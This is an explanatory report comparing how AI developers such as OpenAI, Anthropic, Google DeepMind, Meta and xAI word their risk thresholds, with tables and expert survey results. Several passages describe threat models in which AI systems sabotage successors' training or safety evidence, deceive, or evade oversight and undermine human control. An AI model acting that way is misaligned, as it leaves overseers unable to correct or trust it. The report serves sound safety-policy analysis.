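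The threshold for novel weapons, which Anthropic reworded in May 2026, is much more specific. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use it to design and deploy a new agent from start to finish, when the team would otherwise have had to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. According to the footnotes, the weapons must have the potential to do damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top international programmes, and the specialists might number in the hundreds. The footnotes also define "otherwise" as, for example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

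The third threshold concerns misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate ability to act independently and deceive. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the systems could commit sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. For now, Anthropic thinks such sabotage is most likely inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

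This threshold depends on how a model is used as well as what it can do. Suppose a bank uses a model to answer customers' questions, and an AI company uses the same model to write training code and review safety tests. Only the second use might cross the threshold. A capability evaluation alone could not determine whether it does, because testers would also need to know what the model can access and who checks its work.

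The last threshold is for automated research. Anthropic describes it broadly as the ability to automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. Anthropic currently tests only for AI research, where a model meets the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost.

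The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, so that one year brings as much progress as two did before. If normal progress multiplied the effective scale of AI development by 9 each year, a doubled rate would multiply it by 81. Anthropic measures the speedup against the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI contributed much to research. Automation must also plausibly account for a large part of the speedup.

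Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily meet the threshold, because twice the effort may not produce twice the progress. The July 2026 revision also excludes a case in which AI tools greatly speed up research but other sources of progress decline, so the overall rate of progress stays constant. Anthropic excludes this case because the threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway improvement, and a steady rate could continue without accelerating.

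None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy covers cyberattacks, so a model as good at hacking as Astra would not meet any of them through that skill alone. The skill could count toward the misalignment threshold if it made sabotage more plausible.

### The thresholds compared

The table shows the answers to the four classification questions for both companies' thresholds. Where a threshold has alternative conditions with different answers, each condition has its own row.

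| Threshold | Actor | Baseline | Outcome | Likelihood or amount | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, High | Novices | Tools of 2021 | Known threat | No | Mixed |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, Critical | Expert, or the model itself | No | Dangerous agent | No | Mixed |
| OpenAI, cyber, High | No | "Existing" bottlenecks, undated | Cyber operations | No | Mixed |
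| OpenAI, cyber, Critical: writes exploits | No | No | No | No | Source-based |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical: carries out attacks | No | No | Attack on hardened targets | No | Mixed |
| OpenAI, self-improvement, High | No | Researchers in 2024 | No | No | Mixed |
| OpenAI, self-improvement, Critical: superhuman researcher | No | No | No | No | Source-based |
| OpenAI, self-improvement, Critical: faster progress | No | Pace of 2024 | No | No | Mixed |
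| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical training | No | Weapon deployed | No | Mixed |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Well-resourced team | AI models of 2023 | Weapon deployed | Scale of the weapon only | Scenario-based |
| Anthropic, misaligned AI | The AI systems | No | Higher odds of catastrophe | In words only | Scenario-based |
| Anthropic, AI research: replaces staff | No | No | No | No | Source-based |
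| Anthropic, AI research: doubled progress | No | Progress without much AI help | No | No | Mixed |

Anthropic's two weapons thresholds fall into different classes because the one for known weapons measures how much a model helps, while the one for novel weapons requires that a team using the model could take such a weapon from design to deployment.

The comparison with COVID-19 describes what the weapon could do at its worst, not how much harm to expect from releasing the model, so the threshold is not harm-based. The misalignment threshold is closer to being harm-based because it refers to the odds of a catastrophe. But Anthropic gives no figure for "substantially higher", and the sabotage need only be plausible.

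Some self-improvement thresholds count as mixed, but only because they name a baseline. OpenAI is concerned that research could advance faster than oversight, but the threshold wording does not mention this.

### What the wordings leave out

OpenAI's High biological threshold specifies who gets help, what they make, and what they could have done with older tools. It doesn't specify how many novices would try, how often they would succeed, or how many people would die. Suppose a model raises a novice group's chance of a successful attack from 1% to 3%. If two groups try each year and each successful attack kills 10 people, the model adds 0.4 expected deaths a year. If 50 groups try and each successful attack kills 10,000, the model adds 10,000 expected deaths a year. The model helps each group equally in both cases, so the threshold's wording gives no reason to rate it differently.

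Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons sets a minimum for the weapon's potential damage. It also specifies the team's resources, which would help an intelligence agency estimate how many such teams exist. But the threshold doesn't depend on that estimate or on the team's chance of success. A team that "could" complete a weapon might succeed in nine attempts out of ten or in one out of fifty.

OpenAI's wording for cyberattacks leaves out even the attacker's purpose. When Astra found unknown flaws in the browser and the operating system, OpenAI asked it to write reports and patches, then disclosed the flaws to the software's maintainers. A criminal with the same findings could have sold them or used them to break into computers. Finding the flaws counts toward the first Critical condition in both cases, but the harm depends on who has them and how quickly users install the patches.

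Anthropic's misalignment threshold concerns sabotage by an AI system rather than an attack by outsiders. It covers what the system could do if a person or an accident of training directed it toward sabotage, but does not specify how often the system would attempt it. Anthropic treats evidence about a model's actual tendencies as part of the safety argument that a developer should make after crossing the threshold.

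The AI research thresholds leave out the most, and neither company's includes the speed of oversight. The main user of a model that crossed them would be the developer, so the number of attackers matters less than what faster research leads to. If the pace of progress doubled and the people overseeing it also worked twice as fast, the added danger might be small, but if oversight stayed at its old pace, there would be half as much time to test each new model.

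## How Google DeepMind, Meta and others word their thresholds

Google DeepMind and Meta define their thresholds more in terms of harm than OpenAI or Anthropic do. Google's thresholds for misuse refer to expected harm, and Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes and works back to the model. Neither company says how much harm it means. In 2025, xAI instead set its thresholds as rates on tests.

### Google's expected harm

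Google calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Under version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (22 September 2025), the company sets them by identifying the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then working out the smallest set of capabilities a model would need for each.

A model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if, in a set of reference scenarios, it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". A footnote defines the baseline as a world without generative AI. The levels for cyberattacks and harmful manipulation use the same phrase but don't specify an actor.

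This reads like a harm-based threshold. An assessor who took the wording literally would have to estimate attempts, success rates and damage with and without the model. But Google doesn't define "severe" or say how large the additional harm must be.

It is also unclear whether "severe" describes the expected harm a model adds or the event it makes more likely. Suppose the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people is 0.1%, and a model raises it to 0.2%. The model adds 10 expected deaths a year. If "severe" means at least 1,000 deaths, one assessor could conclude that the model had reached the level because it made a severe attack more likely. Another could conclude that it had not, because it added only 10 expected deaths a year.

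The weapons level is mixed under the four classification questions because it names an actor, a baseline and an outcome but no likelihood or amount. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) puts more weight on the phrase about harm. It classifies Google's cyber level as outcome-based and OpenAI's as capability-based, and concludes that a model could reach OpenAI's High threshold without reaching Google's. This might happen if a model could automate attacks on well-defended targets but defenders with similar tools stopped nearly all of them.

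The gap may be smaller in practice. Google decides how close a model is to a level mainly through "early warning evaluations", which test what the model can do. Its account of this stage includes no estimate of attacks or casualties.

Google considers more of the facts about harm once a model has reached a level and the company must decide whether to release it. It may then look at how many people will have access, how often people have attempted similar misuse, and how bad the results were. To judge whether a model has reached a level, Google compares it with a world without generative AI, so a rival's equally capable model makes no difference. That rival model can affect the release decision, however. If similar public models have few safeguards, Google considers the risk added by its own release likely to be low, so a model could reach a Critical level and still need less protection.

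### What Google changed in 2026

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 April 2026, kept the phrase about expected harm. Its main addition is Tracked Capability Levels, for models that could cause "significant" but not severe harm. There are two so far, and one covers the same kinds of weapons as the Critical level. A model reaches the other if it understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

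In version 3.0, the level for evading oversight was only illustrative, and Google set no rule for acceptable risk at that level. Google now assesses the remaining risk of any model that reaches it, including risk from internal use. It also dropped a higher illustrative level for models that might undermine control even while someone monitored their outputs.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), by a staff member at the research organisation GovAI, points out that the two weapons levels differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", and that Google does not explain the difference. At the Critical level, Google's staff must write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, while at the Tracked level they need only a less formal assessment. If they concluded that a model could help someone carry out a chemical attack that killed 200 people, an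 outsider could not tell from the framework which level applied.

Google defines its two Critical levels for AI research without mentioning expected harm. A model reaches the acceleration level if people have used it to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate. A model that could speed up AI development therefore doesn't reach this level until people have used it that way. A model reaches the automation level if it could do all the work of any Google team that focuses on improving AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost. Anthropic's similar test allows up to five times the cost of human staff, so a model that did the work at three times the cost could meet Anthropic's cost condition but not Google's.

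Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) still used both kinds of level. It found no significant acceleration of the AI research process as a whole, although models were automating some parts of it.

### Meta's chain from outcome to capability

Meta published its first framework in 2025 and announced a second version on 8 April 2026, according to the website CalcSnippets. The new version, *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, begins with catastrophic outcomes Meta wants to prevent. For each outcome, it describes one or more threat scenarios, or ways the outcome could happen. It then lists capabilities that would enable each scenario, and Meta tests for those capabilities.

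In one of the cyber outcomes, an AI system finds and exploits critical unknown flaws in popular software, causing large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. In the matching scenario, the system finds flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find, and does so with much less time or money than anyone would need without frontier AI. The enabling capability is reliably finding and exploiting flaws in complex, real-world code. A good score on a test of that capability is evidence that the model could enable the scenario, but it doesn't determine the model's rating by itself.

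Meta includes an outcome in its policy only if it meets four criteria, which closely resemble the ones OpenAI uses to choose which dangers to track. The novelty criterion is that nobody could currently bring about the outcome in the same way without general-purpose AI.

Some of Meta's outcomes are much closer to harm than others. The cyber outcomes end in casualties or financial loss, though Meta gives no figures for either. They include large-scale scams, which OpenAI's thresholds do not cover. The least severe biological and chemical outcome is the spread of known, medium-impact weapons to people with low or moderate skills. In one scenario for this outcome, a small cell gains enough scientific ability to succeed at complex laboratory work, which is several steps short of an attack.

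Meta's two outcomes for loss of control are failures of oversight. A developer can no longer evaluate a model's safety before deployment, or can no longer monitor the model in use. Meta chose these because many of the eventual harms are hard to foresee, but many routes to them involve the same few failures.

Meta rates each model before adding safeguards. The table gives the conditions and consequences in the 2026 version.

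| Level | Condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | The model could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario | Meta can deploy it, with safeguards that depend on test results and the type of release |
| High | Deploying the model could substantially contribute to a threat scenario | Meta deploys it only if safeguards reduce the risk to Moderate or lower |
| Critical | Continuing to develop the model could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deploying it could "uniquely enable" one and Meta cannot mitigate that risk | The rule for High applies, and Meta also restricts further development |

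### From "uniquely enable" to "substantially contribute"

In 2025 Meta based its thresholds on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, according to the text METR reproduces. If a model reached the Critical level and Meta could not mitigate the risk, the company would stop developing it. The change in the test matters most at this level, because the High and Moderate levels already depended on how much uplift the model gave.

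Suppose a small group wants to make a known toxin and cannot do it with textbooks and an internet search. Three companies already offer models, any of which would enable the group to make it. If Meta then builds a fourth model that is just as good, the group's chance of success stays the same, because it could already use one of the other three.

If a model "uniquely" enables the scenario only when no rival model also does, Meta's model would not have been rated Critical in 2025, though Meta might still have rated it High for its uplift. If all four companies used Meta's old test, none would rate its own model Critical, even though the group could not make the toxin without one of the four models. Only the first model to appear would have met the condition, and only until a second one became available.

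Under the 2026 test, it no longer matters whether the group has an alternative. If Meta's model could guide the group through most of the difficult steps, it could contribute substantially to the scenario, so Meta should rate it at least High. The cyber scenarios support this reading because they compare an attacker's costs with what would be feasible without frontier AI, which excludes rival models from the baseline. But Meta doesn't define "substantially", so a reader could still argue that a fourth model adds nothing.

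The new test also covers help that is useful but not essential. If a model cut the time a team of experts needed to develop a weapon from two years to one, it would not uniquely enable the scenario, but it might well contribute substantially.

How much the change reduces risk depends on what other companies do. Suppose the group has a 2% chance of making the toxin without AI and a 20% chance with any of four companies' models. If Meta alone adds filters, the group uses another model and its chance stays at 20%. If all four companies add filters that each stop the group 90% of the time, independently of one another, the group has about a 34% chance of getting past at least one, and its chance of making the toxin falls to about 8%.

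The new test covers more models, but Meta describes the consequence less strictly. Meta used to promise to "stop development" of a Critical model if it could not mitigate the risk. The heading for that level is now "Develop with Mitigations". In one place, Meta requires catastrophic risks to be "within acceptable levels" before it continues, and in another it requires safeguards to have reduced the risk to Moderate or lower. Either condition could still require a halt, but only the second refers to a level that Meta has described.

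### xAI's test scores

The clearest examples of source-based thresholds come from xAI, the developer of the Grok models. Its draft *Risk Management Framework* (February 2025) listed public tests and left space for a threshold score on each. It gave 15% as an example for a test of practical virology. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, and the best models of January 2025 scored 35.4%, so those models would already have exceeded the example threshold.

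By the end of 2025, xAI had settled on two different measures. Under its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), it would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions in an internal biology and chemistry set. The model also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares its answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. xAI still used the virology test but attached no threshold to it.

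These are source-based thresholds, but they measure a model's behaviour rather than its skill. A model that could explain every step of making a nerve agent would stay within the first threshold if it refused 96% of the restricted questions. The answer rate is therefore closer to a check on safeguards than to a capability threshold, and it can make safeguards look stronger than they are. If a model answers 4% of restricted questions and each rewording counts as an independent attempt, someone who rewords a question 20 times has about a 56% chance of getting an answer.

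xAI's 2025 framework also adopted California's legal definition of catastrophic risk, which applies to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. But xAI did not explain how an answer rate of 1 in 20, or a dishonesty rate of 1 in 2, would keep the risk of such an incident low.

xAI's June 2026 framework drops both rates. xAI now promises to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each major risk and compare the results with acceptance criteria that include a safety margin. Those criteria could be harm-based thresholds if xAI published them as numbers, but the framework gives no numbers for them, and the final decision rests on "an overall judgment". The new approach takes more account of harm, but an outsider could have checked the MASK result under the old one.

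### Microsoft, Amazon and smaller developers

Microsoft uses benchmark scores only as a first screen. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026), staff test advanced models on general skills such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering. A model with frontier-level results then gets a deeper assessment and a rating of Low, Medium, High or Critical in each area of risk.

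For weapons, the rating depends on who gets help and how much. A model is Medium if it gives an expert some assistance with a known weapon. It is High if it gives meaningful uplift to someone with a general scientific education trying to develop and deliver a known weapon, or to an expert working on a new one. It is Critical if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person to use a known weapon, or gives an expert meaningful uplift toward a highly dangerous new one. These thresholds are mixed, while the lower ratings for autonomy are source-based because they depend on the length and complexity of the tasks a model can complete, from under an hour to several days of human work.

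Microsoft uses the same scale again after adding safeguards, and releases a model only if its rating is then Low or Medium. Most developers have no written standard for this second decision. But a model can be rated Low for weapons because it refuses questions about them, and a user who got around the refusals would find the same capability as before. Microsoft also tracks loss of control and harmful manipulation, but is still working out how to set criteria for them.

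Amazon's Critical Capability Thresholds describe model capabilities that could pose severe risks to public safety. Its weapons threshold concerns a model that could guide malicious actors, according to excerpts that METR collected. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, describes a model that enables someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon. The coding company Magic describes one that enables a non-expert to synthesise a viable pandemic agent. All three companies specify an actor and a danger, but not the likelihood or amount of harm. According to METR, Magic and xAI rely on numerical benchmarks much more than most other developers.

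The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory has also published a method, although the leading Chinese companies graded by the Future of Life Institute had no framework. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the laboratory sets "red lines" for intolerable risk and "yellow lines" as early warnings. It analyses each risk by the model's operating environment, the source of the threat, and the capability that would enable harm. Its seven risk areas include several that few Western developers treat separately, such as collusion. Because the method considers the setting and the threat as well as the model, it is closer to a scenario approach than a list of test scores is.

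### Two comparisons of twelve frameworks

METR and SaferAI each compared twelve developers' frameworks in December 2025. METR checked each framework for nine common elements. Only those of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia lacked capability thresholds. Eleven covered the security of model weights, but only seven included a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing. Without that step, a model could appear to be below a threshold because its testers had not tried hard enough.

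This kind of count records whether a framework includes an element but not how demanding that element is. Google's phrase about expected harm and xAI's limit on answered questions each count as one framework with thresholds, though they have almost nothing else in common.

Stelling and colleagues used a finer scale, scoring the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. They gave quotations, reasons and suggestions for improvement with each score. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%, so developers could have improved a great deal by copying one another.

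Companies could improve least by copying one another in risk analysis and evaluation, the part of the assessment that covers thresholds. A company that matched the best score on every criterion there would have reached only 39%, compared with 75% for governance. The median scores were 17% and 20%, respectively. A company with weak internal audits or board oversight could learn from a stronger one, but even the best examples of thresholds fell well short of the standard.

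Stelling and colleagues gave every company less than 25% for defining its risk tolerance, partly because the policies use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without attaching a measurable condition. Even a condition without a number would give assessors a shared test. For example, Google could define severe harm as an attack that injures more people than a large city's hospitals can treat.

The scores depend on judgement and cover only what a company has written down, which may be more or less than it does. The criteria come from a risk management framework whose lead author, Siméon Campos, was also one of the assessors, so a company with a different view of good practice could dispute them. Both comparisons predate the 2026 versions from Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. None of those four revisions added a figure for acceptable harm to its thresholds, so the weakness that Stelling and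 colleagues found in risk tolerance probably remains.

### Where each developer draws the line

The table lists developers roughly in order from source to harm, based on the wording of their main thresholds, with those that state no threshold last. Most developers' thresholds for AI research are closer to the source than their thresholds for weapons.

| Developer and date of text | What the main thresholds depend on | Position |
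|---|---|---|
| xAI, December 2025 | Share of restricted questions answered, and rate of dishonesty on a test | Source-based |
| Amazon, by December 2025 | Capabilities that could cause severe risks to public safety | Mixed, near source |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Help to a named kind of user, or tasks the model can do alone | Mixed, some source-based |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | Uplift by the user's level of skill, and length of tasks for autonomy | Mixed, some source-based |
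| G42, by December 2025 | Help that lets a near-beginner develop a biological weapon | Mixed |
| Magic, by December 2025 | Expert-level guidance toward a pandemic agent, with heavy use of benchmarks | Mixed |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2025 | Environment, source of threat and enabling capability | Mixed, near scenario |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Help with known weapons, a complete path to new ones, and sabotage by AI systems | Mixed and scenario-based |
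| Meta, April 2026 | Substantial contribution to a described threat scenario | Scenario-based |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Uplift that adds expected harm at an undefined "severe" scale | Mixed, nearest to harm |
| xAI, June 2026 | Unpublished criteria for the probability and severity of harm | No stated threshold |
| Naver, Cohere and Nvidia, by December 2025 | No capability threshold in METR's count | No stated threshold |

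## Why developers combine scenarios with capabilities

A developer that wants thresholds to guide its decisions needs ones that staff can check before releasing a model, which favours defining them by capability. The thresholds must also separate dangerous help from ordinary help, which a capability alone rarely does. Most developers combine capabilities with scenarios in their wording, which makes sense as an attempt to meet both needs.

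### The case for a capability trigger

Koessler and colleagues and the Frontier Model Forum both defend capability thresholds as the most practical choice for now. Their reasoning comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. A safety framework needs a trigger that the developer can check before releasing a model.
2. Developers can test a model's capabilities before release.
3. The likelihood of harm depends on attackers and defences that the developer cannot observe.
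4. The trigger should therefore be a capability.

An early check matters most when nobody can undo the release or its effects, as with downloadable weights or a pathogen that spreads from person to person. It matters less for cyberattacks, where small incidents are likely to come before large ones. A company that runs a model as a service could therefore add a trigger that works after release, such as tighter filters once reported losses pass a set figure. Companies can also apply harm-based thresholds before release by estimating expected harm, though the estimate would be much less reliable than a test score.

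Testing capabilities has been harder than developers expected. Caputo and colleagues note that a test shows only the least a model can do, and can miss dangers in a model with "jagged" skills, one that is excellent at some tasks and poor at closely related ones. Anthropic (2026), announcing version 3.0 of its policy, wrote that its preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. A large laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also left the question open, partly because more powerful models are available before such studies finish.

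Anthropic added safeguards as a precaution, but found that its uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. Its experience suggests that the second premise holds much better for some capabilities than for others. Staff can measure a model's score on a virology exam in days, but they may need months and a group of volunteers to find out whether the model would significantly help a science graduate make a weapon. Most developers' thresholds concern this harder-to-measure kind of capability.

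The third premise holds for a developer working alone. But governments know more about attackers and companies know more about their models, so if they shared what they know, they might be able to make an estimate that neither could make alone.

A threshold that doesn't mention likelihood still depends on it, because any choice of how much help is too much assumes something about how many people would try to cause harm and succeed. Koessler and colleagues warn that neglecting likelihood can make thresholds too strict, for instance when attackers have no access to the model or society has improved its defences. It could also make them too lax if there are more attackers than the developer assumed.

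### Why a capability alone is too broad

Suppose a developer required its strongest safeguards for any model with expert-level knowledge of biology. Almost everyone who used that knowledge would be a student, a doctor or a researcher. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a model that helps scientists develop medicines and could also help terrorists develop toxins. Safeguards against misuse also hinder legitimate research. If a million people ask such a model about biology and its filters wrongly block 1% of them, 10,000 people lose help with legitimate work.

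A scenario makes a capability threshold more specific by showing which part of the capability matters. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) bases its threshold for novel weapons on the judgement that scarce human expertise is "currently the primary barrier" to developing them, so the threshold concerns models that can substitute for that expertise. If the main obstacle were expensive equipment, Anthropic would have more reason to worry about a model that could design a cheap alternative.

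The value of a model's help also depends on who receives it. A detailed answer about a failed experiment may tell a specialist nothing new, and someone who has never worked in a laboratory may not understand it, but it could help a recent biology graduate succeed instead of giving up. Testers need to know which of these people the threshold is about to judge whether the answer counts.

Testers also need a baseline to judge what a model's help adds, because a model that repeats a textbook is less worrying than one that solves a problem no textbook covers. Ziosi and colleagues found developers comparing their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models and competitors' models. Koessler and colleagues add that the comparison should be in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

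The scenario also helps developers choose safeguards. Filters and account monitoring may be enough to stop a novice who uses a public service, but they do nothing against a well-funded team that could steal the weights. Ziosi and colleagues argue that safeguards become harder to justify and calibrate when developers no longer tie them to concrete scenarios. The Frontier Model Forum likewise presents outcome-based thresholds as a way to handle capabilities that have both good and bad uses.

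Each detail from the scenario makes the threshold more relevant and harder to test. An exam is enough to check for expert-level biology, but a threshold that refers to novices requires evidence about novices. If it also includes the tools of 2021, the developer needs to know how novices would do with only those tools. Most developers stop adding details at about this point, because a company cannot determine the number of attempts or the amount of damage by studying its model.

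### Why automated AI research resists scenarios

Developers can describe the capability to automate AI research, but they can't connect it to a single event. Anthropic explains its threshold by saying that faster AI research could make many other threats develop very quickly. It mentions energy, robotics and weapons as fields where rapid progress could threaten international security. A scenario for any one of these fields would leave out the others.

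This threshold would need many scenarios, as the safeguards that Anthropic recommends for the industry show. Anthropic says a developer should make a strong argument that users won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, even if a powerful state backs them. The developer should make the same argument about malicious employees, and its controls on staff should cover the chief executive. It should also argue that the models themselves have no dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause catastrophic harm on their own. A biological threshold can be limited to one kind of attacker, but the scenarios for this one would have to cover almost everyone with access to the model, and the model itself.

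Harm-based thresholds do no better, since AI systems that escape human control have no past rate to serve as a baseline, as cyberattacks do.

Developers therefore rely on what they can observe inside the company, such as how much staff work a model could do or how fast progress is. Anthropic says it tests for automation of AI research, and not yet of other fields, partly because AI research is easier to assess. But without a harm to refer to, it is hard to decide where on these scales to set a threshold. Anthropic's previous policy had a threshold at full automation of an entry-level remote researcher's work. Version 3.0 dropped it and kept a much higher one, at which two years of progress would happen in one, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026). Outsiders cannot calculate from these thresholds how much more risk the change allowed.

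### Using harm limits to set capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues, who wrote their 2024 paper at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), propose a division of labour between the two kinds of threshold. They give five reasons to have harm-based thresholds:

- They concern what society cares about. A capability threshold may single out a skill that turns out to be harmless.
- They allow one unit, such as expected deaths, for every danger. Otherwise a company might unknowingly accept a hundred times more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons.
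- They oblige a company to act on its risk estimates.
- They fix the acceptable level in advance, when the company doesn't yet have a finished model that it wants to release.
- They leave developers free to find cheaper or better safeguards, so regulators need not prescribe measures that may soon be out of date.

The main argument against harm limits is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably, because there are few past incidents to learn from, the worst outcomes are rare, and researchers don't understand well why AI systems fail. Another objection is that AI, like electricity, has too many uses for its developers to foresee or be responsible for. Koessler and colleagues reply that regulators can specify which effects count. They think the case for harm limits is strongest where a single event could do great damage and no other company that built on the model could be held responsible.

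Harm limits also give companies a reason to underestimate risk. A company that halves its figures for the number of attackers, their chance of success and the deaths per attack cuts its estimate of expected deaths to an eighth, and each of the three figures may still look reasonable. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that separate assessors each judge one stage of an attack without estimating the total. Setting a harm limit also requires someone to decide how much risk is acceptable, which means putting a value on lives and deciding how cautious to be when the facts are unclear. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make these decisions implicitly whenever they release a model.

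One proposal is that a company should first define harm-based thresholds, then use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. A risk model links the two by tracing the paths from a capability to a harm.

Suppose a company will accept at most 5 additional expected deaths a year from biological attacks by novices. Its risk model assumes that 10 groups try each year and that a successful attack kills 100 people on average. If an AI model raises each group's chance of success by one percentage point, it adds 10 × 100 × 0.01, or 10 expected deaths a year, so the company can tolerate a rise of half a percentage point. Its staff would find the test results that correspond to that much help and set the capability threshold there. They could then judge each new AI model by its test results, without estimating the number of groups again.

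These estimates are still uncertain. If the true number of groups could be anywhere from 1 to 100, the tolerable rise could be anywhere from 5 percentage points down to 0.05. Koessler and colleagues therefore want harm limits to inform capability thresholds but not determine them. Expert judgement and principles of safe design, such as having several independent safeguards, should also count. A company might keep a capability threshold that seems too loose given its estimates, if it has good reason to distrust them or if the capability brings large benefits. This flexibility is sensible when the estimates are poor, but it also lets a company ignore estimates it doesn't like.

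They would also let harm limits directly inform decisions, as one consideration among several. If an estimate exceeded the limit, the company might have to tell its board or a regulator, or run more tests. This would help if a capability threshold was set in the wrong place or had become outdated.

Koessler and colleagues would change their advice if risk estimates improved. They want companies and regulators to improve their methods, practise making estimates, learn how far to trust them, and collect data on near misses and small-scale harm. As estimates become more reliable, harm-based thresholds should arguably play a more direct role. Koessler and colleagues don't say how reliable the estimates would have to be, so a company could always say that they were not yet reliable enough.

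Most developers have adopted the capability thresholds in this proposal but have published no harm limit from which they derived them. OpenAI comes closer than most because it defines severe harm in deaths and dollars. Stelling and colleagues still gave it only partial credit because it does not explicitly link its capability thresholds to that definition.

### Why aviation and nuclear limits do not transfer easily

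The American aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours would be hard to copy for AI. No manufacturer could fly a new airliner for a billion hours before selling it, so engineers calculate the risk from the failure rates of its parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. This method works because the industry has long records for the parts and understands how they fail. The Frontier Model Forum points out that AI has no comparable history and may fail in ways nobody has seen before.

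Misuse also makes AI safeguards harder to assess than aircraft parts, because an attacker who gets past one safeguard will look for a way around the next. Assessors therefore can't safely multiply the safeguards' failure rates as if they were independent.

A numerical limit also has to cover a definite set of events, over a definite time and place. American regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later set a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which left the total about the same. Nobody has a complete list of dangers to add up for a general-purpose AI model. Koessler and colleagues suggest measuring risk over 12 months to fit the business cycle, but note that a biological weapon might take several years to develop. Nuclear regulators in the United States can consider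 the people living within 50 miles of a plant, but an AI model could contribute to harm anywhere in the world.

Even industries with good safety records disagree about how much risk is acceptable. The acceptable yearly likelihood of an accident that kills 1,000 people varies by a factor of 100,000, from one in a million for transporting dangerous substances in Britain to one in 100 billion for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. Most regulators seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries, and few have systematically weighed costs against benefits. An AI regulator that copied one of these limits would also be copying a judgement about what another technology is worth to society.

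At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, experts from the nuclear and aviation industries discussed with AI developers and officials how their industries compare with AI. The OECD's *Insights from the AI Action Summit* (2025) reports that participants raised the lack of incident data and the many uses of AI. Others objected that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. This is a fair reason not to wait for a long record before choosing a limit, since a society can decide how much risk it will accept before engineers can prove that a machine meets the standard. But until they can, the limit is a goal, and a company cannot use it alone to decide whether to release a model.

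### What experts told the OECD and GovAI

In the largest survey on these questions, experts supported capability and harm-based thresholds almost equally. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 experts, of whom 166 took part and 116 finished. The team, from GovAI, the OECD and the University of Oxford, sent most of the invitations to the OECD's own network of AI experts and the rest to AI researchers outside it. In September and October 2024, participants rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

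| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| There should be capability thresholds | 1.13 |
| There should be harm-based thresholds | 1.07 |
| There should be thresholds based on training compute | 0.28 |
| Capability thresholds should show when a model needs more safeguards | 1.21 |
| Harm-based thresholds should inform decisions about release | 1.22 |
| Threat models should inform capability thresholds | 1.05 |
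| Harm-based thresholds should help set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
| A model that exceeds a harm-based threshold should never be released | 0.00 |

The results fit the mixed approach fairly well. Participants wanted capability thresholds to be informed by descriptions of how harm could happen, and were less keen on deriving them from a numerical limit. They were neutral on a strict rule against release, mainly because they distrusted current risk estimates.

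They distrusted capability tests almost as much. The statement that harm-based thresholds are hard to use because reliable methods are lacking averaged 1.23, and the matching statement about the limits of model evaluations averaged 1.21. Both problems can be real without being equally serious, so these ratings don't show that harm is as easy to measure as capability. But they are evidence against assuming that capability tests are already reliable.

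Participants disagreed most about whether to base any thresholds on training compute, and next most about whether capability thresholds should decide when to pause development. They also split by sector on basing capability thresholds on harm limits, the method Koessler and colleagues recommend. Participants from outside the private sector tended to support it, with an average of 0.70, while those from the private sector averaged −0.08. Only about a fifth of participants worked in the private sector, so this comparison rests on few people, and not all of them worked for AI developers.

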